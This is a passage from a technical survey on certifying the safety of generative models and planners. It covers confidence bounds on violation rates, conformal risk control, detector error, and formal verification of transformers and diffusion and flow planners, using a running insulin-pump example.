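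The lower end of the interval is the violation rate at which $x$ or more violations would have probability $\delta/2$, and the upper end is the rate at which $x$ or fewer would. If a tester draws twenty pump commands and finds two violations, the 95% interval runs from 0.012 to 0.317. With 24 violations in 200 draws, it narrows to between 0.08 and 0.17. When $x = 0$, the lower end is zero and the upper end is about $3.7/n$. This is higher than the one-sided 95% bound of about $3/n$ because the two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side.

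BEAVER's bounds can only tighten as the search proceeds, but the ends of a Clopper–Pearson interval can move in either direction as sampling continues. When Nazeri and colleagues plotted one over a growing sample of replies, its ends jumped each time a harmful reply appeared. A tester who keeps sampling until the interval looks good invalidates the stated confidence, because each look is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate. To avoid this, the tester can fix the sample size in advance or use a *confidence sequence*, a series of limits that all hold at once with the stated confidence.

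*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to decide when testing can end. The confidence sequence gives an upper bound on the probability that the next input causes a kind of failure not yet seen. For the pump, this probability starts at 0.12, falls to 0.05 once the tester has seen "set 50", and reaches zero after "bolus 50", even though the model is no safer. The method therefore suits developers who can repair or block each failure they find. It assumes that all inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. No useful bound could be set before seeing the data, because a model might have an unlimited number of rare failures.

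### Random outputs and random prompts

A sampled violation rate can average over two kinds of randomness: the choice of prompt and the model's output. If a tester sends one prompt many times, only the output varies, and the rate applies only to that prompt. If the tester draws a new prompt for each output, the rate is an average over prompts and can hide large differences between them. A model that always breaks the rule on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest has an average rate of 1%, but anyone who sends one of the failing prompts gets a violation every time.

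*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collects 9,000 outputs per model from 90 prompts, computes a failure rate for each prompt, and averages the rates. Because many outputs share a prompt, they provide less evidence about how the model treats prompts in general than 9,000 independent trials would. If each prompt always led to the same verdict, observing no failures would be equivalent to 90 trials without a failure, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 3.3% instead of 0.03%.

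Wadhwa and colleagues use different tools for the two kinds of randomness. They took one prompt from their privacy task, drew 50 contexts at random from a distribution of adversarial texts that can precede it, and ran BEAVER, their tree search, on the prompt with each context. For Llama-3.2-3B, BEAVER certified 29 of the 50 as risky, meaning it proved a violation rate above 10%. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of contexts that BEAVER would certify as risky is 0.432 to 0.718. For Qwen3-4B, BEAVER certified 21, with an interval of 0.282 to 0.568.

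BEAVER proves its result for each context, so only the choice of contexts adds statistical error here. If at least 43.2% of contexts lead to a violation more than 10% of the time, a random reply to a random context breaks the rule with a probability of more than 0.043. The upper end of the interval, 0.718, is less useful because it limits only the share of contexts that BEAVER would certify as risky. The share that is actually risky could be higher, since BEAVER may have run out of forward passes on the other 21 contexts.

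Wadhwa and colleagues add that if the distribution covered 10 billion contexts, 4.3 billion of them would be risky. This follows only if every context is equally likely. Otherwise, the risky contexts could be a small number of common ones that together account for 43% of the probability.

The interval assumes that the contexts in use come from the distribution that supplied the sample. An attacker who finds one risky context can send it every time, which raises the share of risky contexts to 100%. Ordinary users might never write anything like the adversarial texts, and their share could be close to zero. The choice of prompts also changes how the two models compare. BEAVER's main privacy test gave shares of 9% for Llama-3.2-3B and 63% for Qwen3-4B, but on the random contexts Llama's share was 58% and Qwen's was 42%. A buyer who had applied either result to the other set of prompts would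 have been badly wrong about Llama. (Researchers have used similar sampling designs to certify bias, which a later section covers.)

### Prediction sets that contain a good answer

The methods so far measure a model as it is. *Conformal* methods add a rule to the model, such as one for when to answer, and use labelled examples to set the rule so that errors stay below a target. They start from a score for how doubtful an output looks, which can be crude because the labelled examples determine the cut-off. Suppose a developer has 99 examples with known correct answers and sorts the scores of those answers from lowest to highest. A new example from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so the probability that its correct answer scores no higher than the 90th score is at least 90%. A rule that keeps every answer up to that score therefore keeps the correct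 one at least 90% of the time.

A language model has too many possible answers to score them all. Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024), in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency Through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, solve this with a method called SCOPE-Gen. It draws outputs until a running score passes a calibrated cut-off, then applies one filter for near-duplicates and another for low-quality outputs. The final set contains an acceptable output if the first stage produces at least one and neither filter removes them all. The probability of success is the product of the three stages' probabilities, so SCOPE-Gen can calibrate each stage separately. If each stage succeeds 89% of the time, the whole process succeeds about 70% of the time.

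Kladny and colleagues calibrated the method on 600 examples, with a target of at least 70% of sets containing an acceptable output. They repeated the experiment 300 times on each of four tasks. The table compares SCOPE-Gen with an earlier method, conformal language modelling, whose results are in brackets:

| Task | Acceptability checks per calibration example | Outputs in the final set |
|---|---|---|
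| Trivia questions | 2.9 (6.6) | 1.2 (2.0) |
| Chest X-ray reports | 4.2 (20.0) | 7.4 (14.4) |
| News summaries | 3.5 (20.0) | 3.7 (6.7) |
| Completing a molecule | 8.6 (19.3) | 9.4 (17.4) |

Reducing the number of checks matters because in medicine an expert might have to make each one. In these experiments a program made all the checks, and Kladny and colleagues leave tests with human experts for future work. On the X-ray task, calibration failed to produce a usable cut-off in about 20% of attempts.

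The guarantee is poorly suited to safety properties. A radiologist would receive about seven reports, with up to a 30% chance that none is acceptable, and would still have to pick the right one. For the pump, a prediction set containing the commands "set 5" and "set 50" satisfies the guarantee if "set 5" is correct, even though "set 50" breaks the rule. Prediction sets help when a competent person chooses from them, but they do not limit the harm done by the other outputs in the set.

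### The least abstention any rule needs

A system that acts on its own output needs a rule for abstaining (withholding untrustworthy outputs). The usual rule releases an output when its confidence score is above a cut-off. *Conformal risk control* uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off that keeps the average loss among released outputs below a target $\alpha$. The loss can be, for example, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

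Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives a minimum amount of abstention for any such rule. Let $\mu$ be the average loss if the system releases everything, $M$ the largest possible loss, and $r$ the share of outputs released. Released outputs contribute at most $\alpha r$ to the average, and withheld outputs account for at most $M(1-r)$. Therefore:

$$\mu \le \alpha r + M(1-r) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 1-r \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}$$

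For the pump, $\mu = 0.12$ and $M = 1$. With a target of 0.01, the rule must withhold at least $0.11/0.99 \approx 11\%$ of commands. This is slightly below 12% because the target allows a few violations.

Only a score that ranks every bad command below every good one can reach this floor. Suppose the pump's score depends on the first token alone. No "hold" command breaks the rule, but 10% of "set" commands and 50% of "bolus" commands do. Withholding only "bolus" commands leaves a violation rate of $0.07/0.90$, or 7.8%, far above the target. At the next cut-off, the system also withholds "set" commands and so abstains on 80% of all commands. If the score carries no information, the system has to withhold everything.

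Kotte tested six open-weight models on eight datasets that covered tasks such as answering questions and finding names in text. With a target loss of 0.10, the minimum abstention rate on CoNLL, a standard set of news articles used to test name-finding, was 15.6% for a 72-billion-parameter model and 35.6% for a 3-billion-parameter one. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the average loss across models was 0.80 and the minimum abstention rate was 78%. Extracting data into a fixed format had an average loss of 0.03, so it needed no abstention. The models' confidence was a poor guide to their losses, averaging between 74% and 97% while losses ranged from 3% to 80%.

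These floors explain much of why certification usually failed. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, the standard calculation certified 51 at strict targets. A calculation that accounts for the spread of the losses certified 72, and one based on sequential betting certified 80. These counts come from a single preprint, but the floor is better supported because it has a short proof that anyone can check. Developers can also use the floor as a simple first test, by measuring $\mu$ on a held-out sample and dropping the plan if the floor is higher than users would accept.

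Calibration can fail when the examples in use differ from the labelled ones. In 16 cases, Kotte calibrated rules on one dataset and applied them to another whose average loss exceeded the target. The rules failed to meet the target in 14. Adjusting the cut-off after each answer did not solve the problem at any of the seven step sizes Kotte tried. A monitor given the true loss of every output, released or not, correctly withheld certification in all 16 cases, but few systems in use get that much feedback.

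### Controlling risk over time

A hospital may need its error limit to hold throughout operation, even as the model changes. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a clinical assistant that the hospital updates every week. Under its contract, the share of released answers flagged by a rule-based checker must not exceed 5% at any time. Limiting the long-run average is not enough, because an early cluster of errors can break the contract even if the rate later falls below 5%.

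The method works like a series of bets against the claim that a confidence cut-off is unsafe. The stake starts at 1. With a 5% limit and a bet of one half, each answer that passes the check multiplies the stake by 1.025, and each flagged answer multiplies it by 0.525. If the checker flagged exactly 5% of answers, these changes would cancel out on average, and with more flags the stake would tend to shrink. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, so reaching 20 at any point is evidence that the cut-off is safe. This takes 122 answers if none are flagged, or about 250 after a correction for testing fifteen cut-offs at once. The system releases nothing until one cut-off passes, and then uses the most permissive one that has passed.

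Khosravi and Huo prove that, with high probability, the share of flagged answers among those released stays below 5% plus a margin at every moment. The margin shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the number of released answers, so halving it takes four times as many. This is awkward for the hospital, because its contract allows no such margin and it worries most about the early answers, when the margin is largest. They also assume that the failure rate rises steadily as the cut-off loosens and that the safe cut-off does not drift too far between recalibrations.

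Of the ten methods tested, this was the only one that kept to its guarantee without refusing to answer in any setting. The experiments covered 480 simulated streams from eight benchmarks, 160 streams with hostile changes in the data, and 10,300 rounds with models that kept learning. The models' own failure rates ranged from 5% to 34%. The method is more useful when the checker's verdict arrives after an answer goes out, because if the checker can run beforehand, a hospital could block every flagged answer and bring the flagged share to zero.

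### Errors in the detector

A detector that misses some violations makes every limit in this section too optimistic. Let $t$ be the share of true violations it flags and $f$ the share of harmless outputs it flags by mistake. If the true violation rate is $p$, the measured rate is:

$$m = t\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose a developer certifies a model because its measured violation rate $m$ is at most 1%, but the detector misses 20% of violations and raises no false alarms. Then $m = 0.8p$, where $p$ is the true violation rate, so $p$ could be as high as $0.01/0.8 = 1.25\%$. To certify a true rate of at most 1%, the measured rate must be at most 0.8%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this conversion to set the threshold for a statistical test, estimating the detector's true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$ from a small set of human-labelled outputs.

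False alarms raise the measured violation rate, so they can undermine a claim that a model is risky, whereas missed violations can undermine a claim that it is safe. If the detector flags 1% of harmless outputs, a measured rate of 1% could come from a model that never breaks the rule. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses the same error in accuracy scores from language models that act as judges. In its example, the judge approves 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would then score 60%, and one with 90% would score 84%, so the gap between them would shrink from 40 percentage points to 24.

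Correcting for these errors requires a good estimate of $t$, which is hard to get when violations are rare. If 1% of outputs break the rule, a set of 500 labelled outputs will contain about five violations. A detector that catches four of them seems to miss 20%, but the Clopper–Pearson interval for the share it catches runs from 28% to 99%. If it catches only 28%, a measured rate of 1% corresponds to a true rate of about 3.5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small labelled set with a much larger one that only the judge has marked. The large set gives a precise value of $m$, but most of the information about $t$ still has to come from human labels.

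BEAVER's results on insecure code depend on a detector with known errors. Its developers tested it against 50 hand-labelled completions per programming language in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023). Overall, 96% of the code it flagged was insecure, and it caught 79% of the insecure code. Few of its flags were wrong, which supports BEAVER's claims that certain prompts are risky. But it missed 21% of the insecure code, which would weaken any claim that a prompt is safe. The developers considered it good enough to measure a model's overall tendency to write insecure code across hundreds of test cases, which is less demanding than a guarantee about one prompt.

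Average figures like these do not establish how well a detector works on a particular class of cases. A detector that misses 20% of all violations could miss every violation in a class that makes up a fifth of them or less. If overdoses for newborns were a tenth of the pump's violations, the detector could miss all of them and still catch 80% overall. The error rate also depends on which outputs are checked. Suppose a monitor uses this detector to block flagged pump commands. It stops 0.096 of the original 0.12 and lets 0.024 through, so about 2.7% of the released commands contain a 50. Running the same detector on the released commands would give a measured rate of zero, and dividing that by 0.8 would still give zero.

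*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that when an AI judge reviews the actions of AI agents, its error rates depend on what it reads, so rates measured on one agent do not generally apply to another. The paper recommends correcting a result only when the labelled cases cover the agent in question, and otherwise reporting a range. It also recommends a human audit of a random sample. The protocol has not yet been tested on real agents with live judges.

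Developers still need labelled cases even if they ask the same judge several times. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, shows that a majority vote makes a randomised check more reliable if the runs are independent and each is right at least two thirds of the time. A judge that does not recognise newborn overdoses fails both conditions, so the majority will still be wrong after a hundred votes. The zero-failure rule also applies to detectors. To show that a detector misses fewer than 5% of newborn overdoses, a developer needs about 60 labelled examples of them, and the detector must catch every one.

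## Mathematical proofs for networks and generated motion plans

*Neural network verification* can cover every input in a stated region, including inputs too rare for sampling to find. It needs a lot of computation, and most language models and motion planners are much too large for it. Researchers who want proofs about generated motion plans therefore reduce the problem by restricting the random numbers that go into the planner, verifying a small controller that follows the plans, or correcting each plan while the planner is still producing it.

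### How a proof covers a whole region

A verifier passes a set of inputs through the network one layer at a time. The exact set of possible outputs usually has a complicated shape, so the verifier replaces it with an *over-approximation*, a simpler and larger set, such as a box, that contains it. If no point in the final set breaks the requirement, no input in the original set can break it. If some point does, the result is inconclusive, because the network might never produce that point.

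Suppose a robot has drifted a distance $x$ from its planned line, somewhere between one metre to the left ($x=-1$) and one metre to the right ($x=1$). A network with two ReLU neurons computes how fast the robot should move back:

$$a=\max(0,x),\qquad b=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=a+b$$

The requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5 metres per second. The true maximum of $y$ is 1 metre per second, because only one of the neurons can be above zero at a time.

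The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, computes a range for each neuron separately. Both $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, so the method gives $y$ a range of 0 to 2. This range is too loose to prove the requirement because the method does not account for $a$ being zero whenever $b$ is large.

CROWN, the method behind the Alpha-Beta-CROWN toolbox, limits each neuron by a straight line in terms of the original input. For inputs between $-1$ and 1, the lines are:

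$$a\le\frac{1+x}{2},\qquad b\le\frac{1-x}{2}$$

Adding them cancels $x$ and leaves $y\le 1$, which proves the requirement. Branch-and-bound can prove it with intervals alone by splitting the region at $x=0$. On the left half, $a$ is zero and $b$ is at most 1, and on the right half, $b$ is zero and $a$ is at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1 on both.

Splitting on a ReLU neuron that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so splitting on thirty of them can produce about a billion. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast on all of them. They also measured how quickly intervals lose accuracy with depth. When they used intervals instead of CROWN's limits in parts of two test networks, the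 lower limit on the output moved by 5.6 in a four-layer network and by 792 in a six-layer one. The looser limits were still sound, but a limit that is 792 looser is unlikely to prove anything.

### Why transformers are harder to verify

Language models are transformers, a type of network built around *attention*. For each token, an attention layer scores each token it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 (a step called softmax), and takes a weighted average. The scores come from multiplying two lists of numbers that both depend on the input. This means attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, rather than by fixed numbers as an ordinary layer does, and straight lines fit the resulting products poorly.

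Limits on the weights also become loose if the verifier treats each weight separately. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights whose ranges are 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. The ranges alone allow the first two weights to be equal. But the weights must add up to 1, and the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, so the second is at most 0.3 and the first is always larger than the second by at least 0.2.

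Larger networks make the problem worse because each layer starts from a set that the previous layers have enlarged. Generating one token at a time adds another difficulty, because a set of inputs may allow two different next tokens, and the resulting texts may have little in common. The verifier must then either follow both texts, which leads back to the tree of possible outputs, or enclose both in one large set that also contains many points that match no text.

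*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a program can determine if a given transformer encoder, a network that reads a whole text and accepts or rejects it, accepts at least one text. A verifier faces a similar problem when it looks for an input that breaks a rule. For the idealised encoders that theorists usually study, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every encoder. It becomes decidable with fixed-width arithmetic, where every number has a limited number of digits, as on a real computer. Even then, some versions are NEXPTIME-hard, so the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

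These results do not rule out useful proofs. The undecidability result depends on texts of unlimited length. A fixed vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many texts, so a program could in principle check them all. Both results also concern the hardest cases, whereas most verifiers examine a small region around one input.

As of late 2026, the largest sequence models in this line of work appear to be versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Zhang and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, certified properties of its attention layers, such as which token gets the most weight. For the 355-million-parameter version, they certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per input. A search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases, so the properties could hold in more than twice as many cases as they certified. They also verified the 124-million-parameter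 version from input to output, which they believe nobody had done before.

These certificates cover only small changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The changes that Zhang and colleagues calibrated were only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified region contains no text except the original, and even a one-word change to the prompt falls outside it. The results for more than one layer also depend on an error estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Zhang and colleagues call all their results sound and found no counterexample in 450 checks, but a sampled estimate with a safety factor is not a proof. Only the first-layer results are fully analytical.

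Research on tighter bounds continues. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), for example, optimises the softmax step exactly. The models these methods can handle are still much smaller than those in current use. BEAVER can handle far larger models because it only runs them, one prompt at a time, instead of reasoning about regions.

### Sampling only from certified regions

Some motion planners are small enough to verify directly. In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues (2025) work with planners that turn a list of random numbers, called the *latent input*, into a path. If the rest of the process is deterministic, the latent input alone determines whether the path is safe. Their method finds regions of latent inputs that provably give acceptable paths, then draws only from those regions.

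They write the requirements in *signal temporal logic*, a language for quantities that change over time. If $d(t)$ is a robot's distance from an obstacle in metres, the rule "stay more than one metre away for the first 24 time steps" becomes:

$$\Box_{[0,24]}\,\big(d(t)-1>0\big)$$

The box means "always", and a diamond would mean "eventually". Every path also has a *robustness* score, which for this rule is the smallest value of $d(t)-1$ along the path. A path whose closest point is 1.3 metres from the obstacle scores 0.3, and one whose closest point is 0.8 metres away scores $-0.2$. A positive score means the path satisfies the rule.

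The search for safe regions runs as follows:

1. Draw a random latent input and adjust it step by step to raise the robustness of its path.
2. Put a small box around the result, extending 0.01 in each direction, and run a verifier on the planner and the formula together.
3. If the verifier proves that every point in the box gives an acceptable path, extend the box by another 0.005 and check again. Stop when a check fails or the box touches an earlier one.
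4. Repeat from new starting points, for up to twenty boxes.

Let $B$ be the union of the boxes, $G$ the planner, $p$ the original distribution of latent inputs and $\varphi$ the formula. Drawing latent inputs from $p$ restricted to $B$ gives two guarantees:

$$P\big(G(z)\text{ satisfies }\varphi \mid z\in B\big)=1 \qquad\qquad \frac{p(z_1\mid B)}{p(z_2\mid B)}=\frac{p(z_1)}{p(z_2)}$$

The first follows directly from the verifier's result for each box. The second means that restricting the planner does not change the relative likelihood of any two certified inputs. Both require a sound verifier, a deterministic planner and one fixed starting position. A robot that starts somewhere else needs a new set of boxes.

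Giacomarra and colleagues tested the method in four simulated settings. The main experiments used a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a type of model that produces the whole path in a single pass. The table compares it with ordinary guidance, which also raises robustness step by step but proves nothing. Each figure is the share of generated paths that satisfied the formula:

| Task | Original GAN | Ordinary guidance | Certified guidance |
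|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a U-shaped maze | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Turn left at a crossroads | 27% | 72% | 100% |
| Reach a goal past obstacles | 11% | 96% | 100% |
| Fly a drone between buildings | 47% | 99% | 100% |

The original planner performed badly in the maze and among the obstacles even though none of its training paths hit anything there, which shows that training a generative planner on safe data does not make it safe.

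Certified guidance does most of its computation before the robot is in use. It produced 200 acceptable paths in about half a second, while ordinary guidance, which has to search again for every path, took 20 minutes. But each check by the verifier took about two minutes. Extending one box from 0.01 to 0.1 takes 19 checks, or about 38 minutes, and there may be twenty boxes.

For diffusion models, a single check took about two hours, so verifying the same box would take 38 hours. To make verification possible, Giacomarra and colleagues limited the diffusion models to six denoising steps, shortened most of the paths and simplified the formulas. They could not run the drone task. Interval bounds were too loose to be useful, so they relied on CROWN.

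The effect on path quality is harder to judge. Giacomarra and colleagues measured how likely the chosen latent inputs were under the original distribution, and certified guidance chose more likely inputs than ordinary guidance on all four tasks. On the drone task, the average log-likelihood per path was $-47$ for certified guidance, $-71$ for ordinary guidance and $-42$ for acceptable paths from the original GAN. But on the crossroads and obstacle tasks, the certified inputs were more likely than acceptable inputs from the original GAN. This can happen when a method draws mostly from the centre of the distribution and so loses variety.

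The guarantee on relative likelihood does not prevent this because it applies only inside the boxes, and boxes in many dimensions are tiny. A box spanning 0.2 in each of 24 dimensions holds at most about $4\times10^{-27}$ of the original probability. Twenty such boxes could satisfy both guarantees and still produce only twenty slightly varying paths.

### Verifying the controller instead of the planner

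SaGe-MP, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology, leaves the planner unverified. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners via Certified Local Stabilization*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) point out that generative planners often have millions of parameters, while verification of controllers works only up to a few hundred neurons. They therefore treat a finished plan as a fixed list of target positions. A separate control network with fewer than 100 neurons steers the vehicle along the list, and the proof covers only this controller and the vehicle.

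The verifier needs a mathematical model of the vehicle, a set of starting states $X_I$ and a limit on disturbances such as gusts of wind. It chains together 100 time steps of controller and vehicle and computes a *reachable set* $\hat R_k$ for each step $k$, a box that contains every state the vehicle could be in at that time. The plan passes if:

$$\hat R_k\subseteq S\ \text{ for } k=1,\dots,100\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat R_{100}\subseteq X_G$$

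Here $S$ is the set of safe states and $X_G$ is the goal. Because each box is an over-approximation, a pass proves that the modelled vehicle stays safe and reaches the goal from every starting state in $X_I$, under any disturbances within their limit.

The controller has to be small because the computed reachable sets are loose here too. In one comparison, larger controllers tracked the plan more closely, which shrank the vehicle's true reachable set, but the computed set grew. For a planner with three layers of 256 neurons, the computed set grew without limit even though the simulated paths stayed close together.

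A vehicle that followed one certified plan every time would lose the variety that makes generative planners attractive. Nath and colleagues therefore build a library offline. They draw plans from the planner, verify each one and keep those that pass. In use, the planner generates a new plan, and the vehicle follows the most similar plan in the library instead. A theorem gives the number of draws $C$ that makes the substitute close to the original with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

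$$C\ge\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a single draw is sufficiently similar to the new plan. If $p$ is 0.05, sixty draws give a 95% chance that at least one is similar enough. The theorem concerns imitation, not safety. It assumes that no random disturbances act on the vehicle and that the controller could safely follow the new plan and all similar ones. If the planner proposes something dangerous, the vehicle follows the nearest safe plan, which could be quite different from the proposed one.

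Nath and colleagues tried SaGe-MP with several kinds of planner, including a vision-language model that proposes a route from an image and written instructions. The table shows how often simulated vehicles stayed safe:

| Planner and vehicle | Plans as generated | With the controller | Certified plans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, quadcopter in two dimensions (126 plans) | 78.5% | 94.4% | 100% |
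| Flow matching, same quadcopter (108 plans) | 68.5% | 81.5% | 100% |
| Vision-language model, wheeled robot (50 trials) | not measured | 16% | 100% |

The last column is 100% because the library excludes every plan that failed verification. The middle column shows that the controller compensated for much of the diffusion planner's error, but not for the vision-language model's routes, which often ran into obstacles.

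Verifying a plan took between 52 and 123 seconds for the wheeled robot and the two-dimensional quadcopter. For a three-dimensional quadcopter, whose state has twelve variables, verifying a five-second plan took 36 minutes. This is acceptable for building a library of plans in advance but much too slow for checking new plans in flight.

Nath and colleagues also argue that proofs are better than sampling at finding rare failures. In one test, a million random simulations produced seven collisions, while the computed reachable set immediately overlapped the obstacle. They conclude that the method certifies the potential for a collision. However, an over-approximation can overlap an obstacle that the vehicle never reaches, so the overlap alone doesn't prove that a collision can happen. The simulations showed that collisions do happen and gave a rate. The upper end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval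 for that rate is about 14 in a million, which might be acceptable for a toy but not for an ambulance drone.

### Steering each sampling step

Gadginmath and colleagues correct diffusion and flow models during sampling, so they do not need to verify the network. Their method uses a *barrier function* $h$, which is zero or positive for safe outputs and negative for unsafe ones. Sampling starts from pure noise, which is almost certainly unsafe, so the method begins with a relaxed limit and tightens it as the noise disappears.

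Let $x_k$ be the partly denoised output with $k$ steps left. The method adds an allowance $\varepsilon_k$ to the barrier:

$$\tilde h_k=h(x_k)+\varepsilon_k$$

If the initial noise has $h=-4$, the allowance starts at 4 and the noise counts as acceptable. With an allowance that shrinks evenly, the output must have $h$ of at least $-2$ at the halfway point and at least 0 at the end. At every step the method applies the smallest correction that satisfies:

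$$\tilde h_{k-1}\ge(1-\alpha\,\Delta t)\,\tilde h_k$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the margin may shrink, and $\Delta t$ is the step size. If $\alpha\,\Delta t$ is at most 1 and $\tilde h$ starts at or above zero, $\tilde h$ never falls below zero. The allowance is zero at the end, so the final output has $h\ge0$. This safety theorem holds for every sequence of random noise and for safe sets of any shape.

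The code does not quite satisfy the theorem's condition, because the exact correction is hard to compute and the program instead uses a straight-line approximation of the barrier at each step. Gadginmath and colleagues do not prove a limit on the total error this can cause, so their 100% success rate in the main experiments is an empirical result. Developers could close much of this gap by computing $h$ for the finished output and rejecting the output if the value is negative, as a runtime monitor would.

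The approximation seems to have failed in one of Gadginmath and colleagues' preliminary experiments. They tried to force a picture of a window into one corner of an image from Stable Diffusion, which denoises a compressed version of the image and then decodes it. The window came out blurred and in the wrong colours. They blame the decoder, which cannot be reversed exactly. But their barrier measured the decoded image, so according to the theorem, the final image could miss the target only if the exact condition failed at some step.

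A second theorem is meant to limit how far steering changes the model's output distribution. It bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{safe}}\,\|\,p)\le\frac12\,\mathbb E\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\|u_k\|^2}{g_k^2}\,\Delta t\right]$$

Here $u_k$ is the correction and $g_k$ is the noise level, so a correction of a given size adds less to the bound early on, when there is more noise. The proof is flawed because it assumes that the steered and unsteered versions of each step follow normal distributions with different means. The program chooses the correction after drawing the noise, so the steered step need not follow a normal distribution. For example, a correction that cancelled the noise exactly would remove all randomness from the step. The divergence for that step would be infinite, yet the correction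 would add only one half per dimension to the bound. The formula is a reasonable argument for correcting early, but it is not a proven limit, and the safety theorem does not depend on it.

The experiments covered three very different constraints. The first required a diffusion model to follow the Lorenz equations, which describe a chaotic system whose path traces a butterfly shape. The unsteered model produced a convincing butterfly shape that was not the correct path for its starting point, but steering kept it close to the true path.

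In the second, the model had to include a given picture of a window in images of bedrooms. Steering added about 13% to the computing time. The diversity score for the rest of the image fell from 7.35 without steering to between 6.62 and 6.66. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute this loss of about 10% to the shared window, which limits the kinds of room that fit around it.

They also compared schedules for shrinking the allowance and recommended tightening early. An exponential schedule had the smallest approximation error (5.8) and a cubic one the largest (22.7). They attribute the cubic schedule's error to late tightening. By their own formula, however, the cubic schedule has removed 87.5% of the allowance by the halfway point, compared with 82% for the exponential one. The cubic schedule therefore tightens earlier, so the result does not support the recommendation.

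The third experiment used a simulated robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block into place. The constraint limited how sharply the arm's planned movements could change direction, since abrupt movements can damage motors. Over 100 episodes, the original planner broke the limit an average of 14 times per episode, and the steered one never did. Both earned an average task reward of 0.92 out of 1. Planning time rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for a robot that plans ten times a second.

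A smoothness limit is an easy case because the program can compute it from the plan alone. Avoiding collisions would also require a model of how the robot's actions move it and the objects around it. Rules about meaning are harder still. When Gadginmath and colleagues used image classifiers as barriers against inappropriate content, the classifiers sometimes scored unsafe images as safe, so the method did not correct them. As with any detector, the guarantee applied only to the classifier's score, not to whether the image was safe.

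### When the model, the map or the sensors are wrong

All of these proofs start from a description of the world, but for certified guidance and the barrier method, that description does not include the vehicle. A certified path can therefore contain a turn too tight for a real car, or a car with worn brakes may drift off the path.

SaGe-MP includes a model of the vehicle, and its proof carries over to the real vehicle if the two differ by no more than the disturbance limit at every step. In tests with a two-dimensional quadcopter, Nath and colleagues allowed disturbances of up to 0.25 when they used the known equations of motion, but only 0.01 when they replaced the equations with a neural network trained on simulated flights. A learned model adds its own errors, so it would normally need a larger limit.

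*Generative Models in Decision Making* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists "physics hallucination", where a learned model predicts physically implausible movements, among the systemic risks of such planners. A proof based on such a model would be correct for the model but could be wrong for the vehicle. The unsteered Lorenz model's path looked right, which shows how hard such errors can be to notice.

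The proofs for SaGe-MP also assume that the controller receives the vehicle's exact state at every step. The three-dimensional quadcopter can start up to 10 centimetres from its expected position along each axis, but its starting speed and tilt must match the plan exactly. A real drone never meets this condition. Engineers could include a range of speeds and tilts in the starting set, but this would enlarge the reachable sets, and some plans would no longer pass.

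Errors in obstacle positions are easier to handle if their maximum size is known. If a sensor can misplace an obstacle by up to 20 centimetres, engineers can enlarge every obstacle by 20 centimetres on each side before verification, so that the proof covers any error up to that size. This leaves less room to move, since a one-metre gap between two obstacles shrinks to 60 centimetres. Without such a margin, a certified path may be only just acceptable, because certified guidance requires only that robustness be above zero. A margin does not protect against obstacles that are missing from the map.

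Each time an obstacle moves, the plan needs a new check. Nath and colleagues can test stored reachable sets against a new arrangement of obstacles in about 0.12 seconds. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 18 centimetres in that time, so the check would need either a margin or a prediction of where the person is going.

SaGe-MP is the only one of the three methods that has been tested on hardware. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used an image of the scene and written instructions to plan routes for a small wheeled robot. In one demonstration the robot had to avoid every item of food on the floor, and in the other it had to drive over a burger and avoid the rest. It reached the goal both times and stayed within the computed reachable sets, although Nath and colleagues had trained the controller only on plans from a different type of planner.

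The demonstrations are the only physical evidence that the vehicle model and disturbance limit were adequate. If we treat them as two independent trials without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 78%.

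## Experiments with enforcing constraints during generation

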